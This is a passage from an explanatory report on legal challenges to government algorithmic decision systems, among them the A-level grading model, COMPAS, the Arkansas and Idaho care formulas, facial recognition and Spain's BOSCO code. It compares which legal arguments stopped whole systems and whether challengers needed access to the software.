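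Parfitt-Ford's lawyers also called the results irrational, arguing that the model ignored relevant evidence, such as teachers' predictions, and used irrelevant evidence, such as the school's past success. Cornerstone Barristers' *Legal action threatened over model ‘standardising’ A-level Grades* (2020) gives the example of a pupil whose school submits an A in both mathematics and further mathematics. The model lowers the mathematics grade to a B because that class is large, but keeps the A in further mathematics because that class is small. Such cases seem to have occurred. Ofqual's figures show that, among pupils taking both subjects, the share with a higher grade in further mathematics rose from 0.2% in 2019 to 3.1%. But irrationality is difficult to prove, because judges do not ask whether a better method was available.

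Discrimination would have been harder to show from the national figures. Halfon cited Department for Education data showing that, at grade C and above, the gap between schools' grades and the model's was 10.42% for poorer pupils and 8.34% for better-off ones. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports the opposite pattern at A and A*. (CAGs, or centre assessment grades, are the grades schools submitted.) Meadows argued that what mattered was the final grades, in which the gaps between groups had hardly changed from earlier years. Parfitt-Ford's barristers objected that a model that reproduced past results would also reproduce past disadvantage.

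The data protection argument was that the model profiled pupils by their school and cohort, so it was neither fair nor accurate about them as individuals. Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual’s exam algorithm* (2020) says the lawyers also relied on the rules about automated decisions. That would have raised the question of whether the process was fully automated, given that it used teachers' rankings.

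The Good Law Project also objected that pupils had no proper appeal. Pupils could complain directly about bias or discrimination, but only their school could appeal on the ground that the model had produced the wrong grade. Parfitt-Ford raised another procedural objection by letter, that the final model was not the one Ofqual had announced after its consultation.

No court ruled on any of these arguments. The Good Law Project had asked for an appeal on academic merit and a rule that no result could fall by more than one grade. Both changes would have left the model in place, so the group's clients got more from the model's withdrawal than their lawyers had requested.

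### What caused the withdrawal

The campaigners gave the legal threat much of the credit. Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020) reports that Parfitt-Ford's lawyers were less than 24 hours from filing a claim. Foxglove's *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!* says that he and Foxglove forced the government to change course, though it also mentions mass petitions and "national disgust". Good Law Project credits public pressure, which it says came "in no small part" from itself and its supporters.

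Taylor gave MPs a detailed account of that weekend but did not mention the letters. He said the board had concluded that the mock appeals were getting out of control. It expected 85% to 90% of candidates to get their school's grade anyway, while a small number would miss out because they had no suitable mock result. The appeals would also take time, and pupils could lose their university places while they waited. By Sunday evening the board saw no other orderly way to award fair grades.

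Taylor had reasons to present the decision this way. It made Ofqual look independent and put much of the blame on Williamson's late change of policy. Public bodies also rarely admit giving in to a threat of legal action. The two sides were already disputing responsibility for earlier decisions. Taylor said Williamson had cancelled exams without further consultation. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* reports that the department replied that it had listened to several parties, including Ofqual.

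But the order of events supports much of his account, because the mock appeals route was in trouble before the lawyers could have filed anything. The law still influenced the outcome, partly through Ofqual's own reading of its duties. Its board believed that Williamson's version of the appeals would break its obligation to award valid grades, which left it few options. The letters probably added to the pressure by showing that a court might soon examine whatever Ofqual did next.

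Scotland's reversal contributed to England's by prompting Williamson to promise the appeals based on mock exams, which then failed, and by showing that a government could restore teachers' grades within days. It was not enough by itself, since ministers in England had seen it and still issued the model's results.

Pressure from Conservative MPs may also have mattered, but Ofqual's witnesses did not say so. Conservative members of the committee fiercely criticised the model in September, two weeks after it was withdrawn. One of them, David Simmonds, said he was by then receiving far more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results.

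The most convincing explanation for why the government could not wait, as it had after earlier warnings, is the harm to so many families at once. Ofqual told MPs that neither its equality analysis nor the prospect of appeals and autumn exams could make up for the sense of unfairness. Universities were filling their places, and GCSE results were days away. Dickens cites reports that the model would decide 97% of those grades.

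Abandoning the calculated grades was also relatively easy. Unlike the Australian ministers responsible for Robodebt, ministers in England had not built savings from the model into several years' budgets. Swan told MPs that changing the GCSE grades was "pretty straightforward", because the exam boards only had to replace the calculated grade with the one the school had sent in June.

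## Which legal arguments stop a system, and which only correct one decision?

Challengers usually affect more decisions by arguing that the law does not allow a system than by arguing that its results are wrong. A benefit recipient who proves that an agency miscalculated her debt gets a new calculation, but if she proves that the agency had no power to calculate debts that way, she casts doubt on every debt it calculated by the same method. Challengers have also stopped systems by alleging bias, unfairness or faulty logic, but mainly when the fault lay in a fixed rule or when officials had not checked for it as the law required.

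### What each side has to prove

The lawyers in the four main cases relied on five kinds of argument, including irrationality. A decision is irrational in law only if no reasonable public body could have made it, or if there is a serious gap in the logic behind it.

| Ground | Who must prove what | How far a win reaches | Did a court decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The challenger shows what the system does; the public body must point to legislation that allows it | Every decision made the same way | Robodebt: no, the government conceded. Exam grades: no |
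| Proportionality and safeguards | The challenger shows an interference with a right; the state must justify it | The system, or the legislation behind it | SyRI: yes, and the State lost |
| Fair procedure | The challenger shows that people had no proper chance to answer | One decision, or all of them if the scheme denies everyone that chance | Loomis: yes, and he lost. SyRI and exam grades: no |
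| Discrimination | The challenger shows that a group fares worse or gets different treatment; the public body may then have to justify this | The system, if the cause is in its rules or model | Loomis: his due process argument about gender failed. SyRI: the court found only a risk. Exam grades: no |
| Irrationality | The challenger shows that the reasoning cannot support the result | One decision, or all of them if the faulty step is in the program | Robodebt: no, the government conceded. Exam grades: no |

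These arguments overlap. The consent orders in Amato's case called the conclusion that she owed a debt irrational, but the reasoning failed because averaging did not supply the finding that the Social Security Act required. The pupils' lawyers had a vaguer legal standard, so Ofqual could have argued that its grades were reliable enough to meet it.

A challenge to the government's legal authority also needs the least technical evidence. Amato's lawyers had to know what Centrelink had done with her income, which nobody disputed, and what the Act required. A challenge to a statistical model's accuracy needs data on many other people, which often only the government or the developer has.

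Only Loomis and SyRI ended in a contested judgment, so these four cases are too few to show which arguments work best.

### Stopping a system without disputing its results

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. People who depended on the care for tasks such as dressing and bathing sued, saying the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

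The claimants succeeded because the department had not given the public the adequate notice required before adopting a rule of this kind. Their argument had little to do with how the algorithm assessed anyone's needs. A trial court temporarily stopped the department from cutting the claimants' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. The justices also held that the claimants did not have to go through the department's own appeals first.

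In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen went further and barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules. The care programme had 8,800 people in it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. Seven of them had brought the case. If they had argued only that their own hours were too low, they might have got more care for themselves but left the formula in place for everyone else.

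A more recent American case involved a language model. In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and writing. A DOGE official, Justin Fox, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses.

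In May 2026, federal judge McMahon (2026) ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that DOGE had no statutory authority to select or end the grants. Congress had given the endowment's chairperson power over grants, but the acting chair had told DOGE "it's your decision". He had also asked Fox to spare projects whose stated reasons showed no connection with DEI, but DOGE had refused.

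The government argued that the court would have to check whether each grant was labeled correctly. McMahon disagreed, writing that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label had marked the grant for termination either way. The court could therefore decide the case for all the recipients together. She ordered the government to rescind every termination notice, but did not order it to pay the money immediately.

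ChatGPT may have changed few of the outcomes. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40, and it also ended grants that had no DEI label. The case is therefore weak evidence about automated decisions, but it shows that a challenge to legal authority can succeed without anyone working out how often the software was wrong.

### How arguments about bias can succeed

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition and won an argument about bias without proving that there was any. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The Court of Appeal's summary of its ruling, *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), estimates that the police scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments. Bridges was not on a watchlist, but he had been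 near the cameras twice in Cardiff.

He lost in the lower court but won on three of his five grounds of appeal. The judges agreed that the rules did not make clear whom the police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. They found the police's data protection assessment deficient because it assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. They also found that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

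A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and seen no sign of bias. But he did not know the race or sex of everyone who had walked past the cameras, because the software deleted faces it did not match. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, so Bridges's expert also could not tell whether the software was biased.

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal said at paragraph 199 that it was not its role to choose between the experts. It ruled against the police because they had never tried to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias. A developer's secrecy had prevented Loomis from proving an error, but in *Bridges* it did not excuse the police from checking for one.

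Bridges lost on proportionality, the ground that had defeated SyRI. The judges weighed the possible benefits of facial recognition against its effect on Bridges himself, which they considered minor. The Hague court had instead weighed what the SyRI legislation allowed agencies to do to anyone. A proportionality claim is therefore much weaker when the court considers only the harm to the claimant.

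The British government's visa-streaming tool could be challenged more directly as discriminatory, because nationality was one of its inputs. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, used it to rate applications red, amber or green by how much scrutiny they needed. Officials approved about 99.5% of green applications but 48.59% of red ones, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Those figures do not prove that red ratings caused refusals, since weaker applications may have been more likely to be rated red.

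The Home Office automatically gave a red rating to visa applicants whose nationality was on its "suspect" list. A nationality could be listed if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying. Refusals could therefore keep a nationality on the list, which led to more red ratings and probably more refusals. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), represented by Foxglove, argued that this loop was irrational as well as discriminatory.

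Britain's Equality Act normally prohibits discrimination by nationality, but a minister can authorise closer scrutiny of visa applications on that basis. Foxglove argued that the Home Office's visa tool went beyond scrutiny and influenced the decisions themselves, citing a 2017 report in which the immigration inspector called it a "de facto decision-making tool". So even this claim of bias depended partly on what the minister had authorised. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

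A French case may be a better test of discrimination as a legal ground. In October 2024 a coalition asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the scoring algorithm used by CNAF, the national family benefits agency. The coalition objects to the scale of the surveillance and says the algorithm deliberately targets the most disadvantaged people. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that France's human rights ombudsperson supported the discrimination claim in an opinion sent to the court. The case was still undecided in January 2026, when ten more organisations joined it.

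### Unfairness and bad logic inside the program

Arguments about fair procedure often concern how officials treated one person, but Nathan Roberts used one to challenge a whole scheme. In early 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions took more than £500 from his Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and paid it to his landlord for alleged rent arrears. Nobody had told him about the landlord's request or asked whether he owed the money.

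DWP staff followed a computer program that specified what information to enter and then what the outcome should be. The DWP had no written policy against contacting tenants, but in January 2025 the High Court treated the program's instructions as a policy, and ruled it unlawful because it gave tenants no chance to respond before deductions began. *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court* (2025), published by Garden Court North Chambers, where Roberts's barrister practises, estimates that the department makes perhaps hundreds of thousands of deductions a year without checking with the recipient.

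The DWP needed four attempts to explain to the court how the process worked. Its first explanation left out something significant. The department gave it while arguing that the case should not go to a full hearing, so the judges could have refused one without knowing what the program did.

In a later case, *R (Shakoor) v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*, the judge noted that the DWP had revised its guidance to make clear that officials have a choice. The judge thought the revision appeared to deal with the criticisms in Roberts's case.

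An irrationality challenge can have an equally broad effect when the faulty step is in the software. In a 2020 case described by Privacy International, a campaign group, the DWP's program could not recognise that two similar salary payments received in one month belonged to two different months. The court saw no reason why the department could not modify the program, and held that its failure to do so was irrational. The cost of fixing the fault did not justify leaving it in place.

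Both rulings concerned a step that the program repeated for everyone in the same position. If an official had forgotten to contact Roberts, or had typed in the wrong salary, the same legal grounds would have led only to a correction of the individual decision.

### What a count of cases can and cannot show

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, the largest count among these sources. Challengers succeeded in 102 of the 120 finished cases, or 85%. This is probably far higher than the success rate for everyone who objects to such a decision, because many of the cases came from published settlements and enforcement actions, and people who gave up before filing a claim are not counted.

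Stewart mainly compares challengers who obtained evidence about the system with those who did not, rather than comparing legal grounds. The study also counts both a settlement of $50,000 or more for one person and a ruling that ends a whole system as successes, so its count cannot show which arguments stop a whole system.

In six of the cases, the challengers obtained full evidence about the algorithms of online platforms but lost because of Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. This is a small sample, and the defendants were private companies rather than governments, but the cases show that even complete evidence about a system cannot win a case if the law does not recognise the claim.

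### Undoing a win by changing the rules

The main objection to arguing that a government lacked legal authority is that it can lose in court and then give itself that authority. Arkansas did something close to this. After Griffen barred the algorithm in May 2018, the department adopted an emergency rule, which needs no public notice, that let it keep using the algorithm. A panel of state legislators approved the rule. Griffen suspended it and held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt ruling 5–2 in April 2019.

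By then the department had adopted a permanent rule in the ordinary way, after inviting public comments and holding five hearings. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October 2018, less than five months after imposing it.

The ban had been hard on some of the people it was meant to help. Almost 2,400 applications were waiting, and more than 2,800 people were overdue for an annual assessment. The claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said nurses could have gone back to their own judgement. But the federal Medicaid agency told the state it would not approve this, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

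Supporters of legal-authority challenges reply that a government that has to legislate must openly state and defend what it wants to do. The Australian officials who left averaging out of the Cabinet papers seem to have understood this, since a bill would have exposed the method before the scheme began. In Arkansas, the new rule at least led to public hearings. The department replaced the algorithm with a different method in January 2019, though nothing shows that the hearings were the reason. De Liban's organisation then heard from about 30 people who had lost their place in the programme after being assessed with the new method.

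The amount of debate depends on what kind of rule the government needs. The Dutch Parliament had passed the SyRI act without debating it. After Bridges won, the police did not need an act of Parliament, because the court had objected to gaps in their policies, which they could rewrite themselves.

In September 2024, London's Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy that limited live facial recognition to three situations: crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggested a wanted person would be. The policy also set out who could go on a watchlist and who had to authorise each deployment.

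Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy. In February 2024, officers had stopped Thompson and threatened him with arrest after the software matched him to an image of his brother. He and Carlo argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion, and did not ask the court to rule on the mistaken match. They lost in April 2026, when the High Court of Justice found in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) that the safeguards were materially different from those criticised in Bridges's case.

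The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the police had breached the equality duty, although Bridges had won on the second point. The judges refused to admit expert reports on how widely the police could use the cameras and how well they worked, because the reports did not help decide whether the policy was lawful. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

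Constitutional and human-rights rulings are harder for a government to bypass. Congress could give DOGE power over humanities grants, but McMahon also found that ending them had breached the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the guarantee of equal protection, and an ordinary statute cannot authorise either breach. Her order also bars the government from ending the same grants again for substantially similar reasons, though it can still act against a grant on lawful, individual grounds.

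### What a concession costs

The government gave way in the challenges to Robodebt, the exam grades and the visa tool. For the people affected, this can be better than a judgment because it comes sooner and helps those who never sued. JCWI had asked for a court order prohibiting use of the visa tool until a full review. The Home Office gave it much the same thing without a hearing by promising to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, as Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* explains.

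When a case ends without a court ruling on the arguments, the next challenger has little to rely on. The Home Office said it did not accept JCWI's allegations, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). No court decided whether the tool was discriminatory, or whether a colour rating could be influential enough to become part of the decision, so the Home Office could design a replacement according to its own view of the law. Amato's consent orders were clearer because they declared what was wrong with her debt, but they carry less weight as precedent than a judgment given after both sides have argued the point.

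Lawyers can carry experience from one case to the next even when the first sets no precedent. Monckton Chambers notes that the barrister Ciar McAndrew acted in both the visa and exam cases, and Foxglove was also involved in both. Parfitt-Ford's lawyers sent their letter to Ofqual eleven days after the Home Office had given way. But this mainly helps people who can find the same lawyers.

Challengers cannot easily hold out for a ruling. A lawyer's first duty is to the client, who may care more about getting her money back than about clarifying the law. A hearing can also produce a precedent that favors the other side, as Thompson and Carlo found.

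The DWP ignored two letters threatening judicial review and refunded Roberts only after he had started the case, which still went to judgment. His barrister's chambers point out that a claimant could easily argue that the principle in that judgment also applies to deductions for water or fuel charges.

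## Does a challenger need to see inside the system?

Whether a challenger needs to see inside the system depends mainly on what they have to prove. Eric Loomis had to prove an error in his COMPAS score, which he could not do while the developer kept its method secret. In the SyRI case, secrecy hurt the government instead, because the Dutch State had to justify the system's intrusion on private life and could not do so without revealing its model. Secrecy usually hurts the side with the burden of proof, since that side loses if there is too little evidence.

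Some American courts have complicated this rule by holding that people who cannot check a decision have suffered a legal wrong, even if the decision was correct. A challenger in those courts only has to prove that checking was impossible, and the system's secrecy helps prove that.

Secrecy about the software mattered much less in the other two main cases. Anyone with payslips could find Robodebt's mistake by arithmetic. Ofqual published its formula on results day, which let outsiders work out why small classes had done better. But the formula did not help a pupil prove she deserved a higher grade, because she had no exam paper to compare her grade with.

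### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much a teacher improves pupils' test results. The software company SAS produced the scores by comparing the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

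SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district never checked the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, although he saw far more of the code than any teacher could.

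Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might alter all the other scores. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which an appeal court overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers because the urine samples from their drug tests had been destroyed, so they could not have them retested. The controllers did not have to show that the tests were wrong. Smith held that due process gave the teachers a similar right to test the accuracy of their scores.

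The teachers' claim about secrecy survived, but they lost their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too flawed to be a rational way of judging them. Smith wrote that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

Smith's ruling refused the district's request to dismiss the secrecy claim without a trial, but it did not decide the claim. The district had already dropped the SAS scores in 2016, and it later settled. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

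Houston argued that the score was only one factor, a defence that had worked against Loomis. Smith replied that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard a score the district used to identify ineffective teachers. Precedent also entitled the teachers to enough detail about the reasons for a dismissal to show any error. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, had thought it sufficient that Loomis could check his answers and dispute the result.

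### What the Idaho claimants found

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare used software to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities living outside institutions. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and the software added or subtracted money for each answer. For one woman's 2011–12 budget, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation.

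When the department cut budgets in 2011, people sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. They first won because the letters announcing the cuts did not explain them, which they could argue without knowing the formula. The court restored the old budgets and barred further cuts until the department sent adequate letters and let the claimants copy documents it had used in the calculations. The case grew into a class action for about 3,600 people.

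The claimants then investigated the software. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what the evidence showed:

- The department began with 3,512 records but could use only 733 of them to build the tool. One of the discarded records gave a person's budget as $24 million.
- One region of the state was substantially under-represented in the data.
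- The department's own staff estimated that the tool would give up to 10% or 15% of participants too little money, but the department had never checked how many people this had happened to.
- Before the department abolished a human review of the figures, staff had raised 62% of budgets after reconsidering them.

Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated due process. He ordered the department to plan improvements and regular testing. He also awarded the claimants more than $400,000 in legal fees. The award included the cost of investigating the tool, because understanding it "was crucial to the prevailing arguments".

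This is the clearest example among these cases of access changing the result. Without access, the claimants might have won little more than better letters. The Houston teachers had also challenged the accuracy of the scores, but Smith asked only whether using them was rational, a test that governments rarely fail. Winmill asked how likely the system was to take benefits away by mistake, and the department's own records and witnesses helped answer that question.

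The Idaho assessment included a commercial booklet of about 20 pages. Assessors transferred its scores by hand, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing. The publisher said that copying would cost it money and encourage people to prepare their answers. Winmill held that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed this harm. He suggested disclosing only the necessary pages, under a court order to keep them confidential.

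The two sides had already agreed to disclose the rest. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), issued three months later, gives any member of the public the right to inspect and copy the department's models, software and data, apart from the booklet. Repairing the system has been much harder. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the claimants' lawyers, reports that the department had still not introduced a fair replacement when the court appointed an official in 2024 to speed up the work.

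### A smaller request in Kansas

John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat. A risk assessment called the LSI-R rated him high risk, and the judge placed him under a form of probation supervision that Kansas reserves for people rated moderate risk or above. Walls argued that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem. He asked for the full assessment but got only the cover page, which gave scores for general topics.

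In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and ordered that Walls see the questions on his assessment, his answers and the score for each one before the trial court sentenced him again. It held that both a state statute and due process required this. Kansas law made the judge's choice of supervision depend on the assessment, so Walls, unlike Loomis, did not have to prove that the score had made a difference.

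Walls also asked for less than Loomis did. Loomis already had a list of questions and answers and wanted to know how the software weighed them. Walls did not request any proprietary material, and the court expressly excluded it from its order. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent. Even so, a defendant who can see the points for each answer can look for a wrong entry and work out how much it changed his score.

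### Testing COMPAS from the outside

Researchers can test COMPAS without its formula, as the State's lawyers pointed out in Loomis's case. ProPublica did this in 2016 with records from Broward County, Florida. It looked at more than 7,000 people who had received COMPAS scores after an arrest in 2013 or 2014, and checked whether prosecutors charged them with a new crime within two years.

Freeman reports the main results. About 61% of the people COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend did so, but its forecasts of violent crime were right only 20% of the time. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. This is the false-positive rate. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as low risk. (Freeman describes this last pair as shares of the people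 rated low risk, but ProPublica calculated them as shares of the people who reoffended.)

Black defendants in the data reoffended more often than white defendants. After adjusting for this and other factors, ProPublica still found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sides could be right about the numbers. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a tool generally cannot meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates.

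In an invented example, a tool labels 100 people in each of two groups as high or low risk of reoffending. In both groups, 70% of people labeled high risk reoffend and 20% of those labeled low risk do, so each label means the same thing regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Labelled high risk | 60, of whom 42 reoffend | 20, of whom 14 reoffend |
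| Labelled low risk | 40, of whom 8 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| False-positive rate | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in group B. The tool has to label more people in group A as high risk because more of them reoffend, and 30% of those labels are wrong. The general relationship is:

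F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

- F is the false-positive rate.
- p is the share of the group that reoffends.
- v is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk tool can't have the same false positive rate for both while also identifying the same share of reoffenders in each group and having the same share of its high-risk labels prove correct. The exception is a tool that never gives a high-risk label to someone who will not reoffend.

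Setting a higher threshold for group A could equalise the false-positive rates, but a high-risk label would then mean different things in the two groups. A judge may care most that a label always means the same thing, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend may care more about having the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a false label. There is no mathematical way to choose between these priorities. Base rates can also be misleading, because ProPublica counted new charges, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce that difference.

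Statistical evidence of bias is easier to collect than to win a case with, because the developer can answer one measure of fairness with another, and a court must then decide which one the law requires. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did not have to decide that in Loomis's case, since he had made no claim about race. It noted that the developer, Northpointe, disputed ProPublica's analysis, and it made the concern about racial bias one of its five printed cautions.

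A claim about race would still have been difficult. ProPublica's data came from Florida, and Wisconsin had not completed its own study. The data also described groups, so it could not show that Loomis's own score was too high. He would have needed to know how the software scored him, or to persuade the court that judges should not use such a tool in sentencing anyone.

### A right to an explanation in Europe

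European law now gives people a stronger claim to information. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her a poor credit risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

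An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. The case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives a person subject to a solely automated decision a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (paragraph 58).

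The explanation also has to be understandable. At paragraph 59 the court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with Austria's data protection law, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

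The credit agency was a private company, but the GDPR applies to public bodies too. The right is most useful for an individual challenge, because a person learns how her data led to her own result but nothing about anyone else's. She may also be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She may understand the decision, but she cannot verify the score or see how it would change if one of the facts were different.

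### Spain's Supreme Court and the BOSCO code

Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to disclose the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for help with its electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation, had asked for the code in 2018. The national transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code, and Civio lost two court cases over the refusal before the Supreme Court's ruling.

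The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) quotes the second of those rulings at length. In that April 2024 ruling, the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, accepted that the government owned copyright in its software. It also accepted a ministry official's warning that attackers could search the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach linked tax and social security records. BOSCO's own data could reveal that an applicant was disabled or a victim of gender-based violence.

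The Audiencia Nacional held that Civio had not disproved these risks. This put the burden of proof on Civio, which had never seen the code, much as the Wisconsin court had done to Loomis. The judges added that people could still challenge BOSCO's decisions in the ordinary way, because the program was only a tool within an administrative procedure. But someone who is wrongly refused may not know that the program made a mistake, or that it made the same one for other people.

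The Supreme Court reversed this ruling on 11 September 2025 and held that Civio should have the code. According to Civio (2025), the court held that neither national security nor intellectual property is an absolute limit on the right to public information. Civio did not have to find an applicant whom BOSCO had wrongly refused, because it was enforcing a right to information rather than contesting a decision. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), a Spanish journal article, argues that government algorithms should be as transparent as regulations because they also determine decisions in advance.

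### The case for secrecy

Governments have three main reasons for keeping systems secret. The first is that people might game them. This is a serious concern in fraud detection, where fraudsters could stay below a published threshold. It is much weaker for a program like BOSCO, which is supposed to apply eligibility rules already published in a decree. People also can't change some of the facts a system uses, such as their age at first arrest.

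The second reason is security. The Spanish ministry's warning was plausible, since code can reveal weaknesses and BOSCO was connected to sensitive records. But outside experts who read the code may find weaknesses before attackers do. An agency can also withhold passwords and details of its network without hiding the rules that decide who gets help. At the Supreme Court hearing, Civio asked for at least the part of the code that makes the decision, if the judges would not grant access to all of it.

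The third reason is that a developer forced to publish its method may lose customers to competitors, and fewer companies may then want to sell to governments. In Houston, Smith agreed that due process did not entitle the teachers to SAS's trade secrets, but he wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". That remedy would stop the district from dismissing teachers based on scores they had no way to check. It is fairer than the Wisconsin approach, which also protected the developer's secret but let judges keep using the score, with only a printed warning to protect defendants.

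Courts have been more willing to order full disclosure when the government owned the software. Idaho's department had built its own budget tool and BOSCO belonged to a Spanish ministry, whereas private companies owned COMPAS, the Houston software and the Idaho booklet. Ownership does not fully explain this, because the Dutch government controlled SyRI's risk models and the court did not make it release them. An agency that buys a product whose workings are secret may later be unable to defend its decisions, as happened in Houston.

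### When access is not enough

Among the finished cases in Stewart's survey of legal challenges, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence about the system (93%), but in only one of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not claim that access caused the successes.

The way Stewart classified the cases may also exaggerate the difference. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if they had only a general complaint. Specific claims are more likely to succeed regardless of access.

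The survey suggests that challengers often do not need the program itself. They won 56 of the 58 finished cases in which they had only partial access, meaning they knew the system's outputs or could infer a pattern but did not know its inputs or logic. In one of Stewart's examples, a US agency obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after the pattern of rejections showed that its hiring software was filtering out applicants over 55.

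Access also does little to help people who cannot interpret what they receive. Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. Their study covers forensic software, including facial recognition and programs that analyse mixed DNA samples, rather than risk scores, but the obstacles are likely to be similar.

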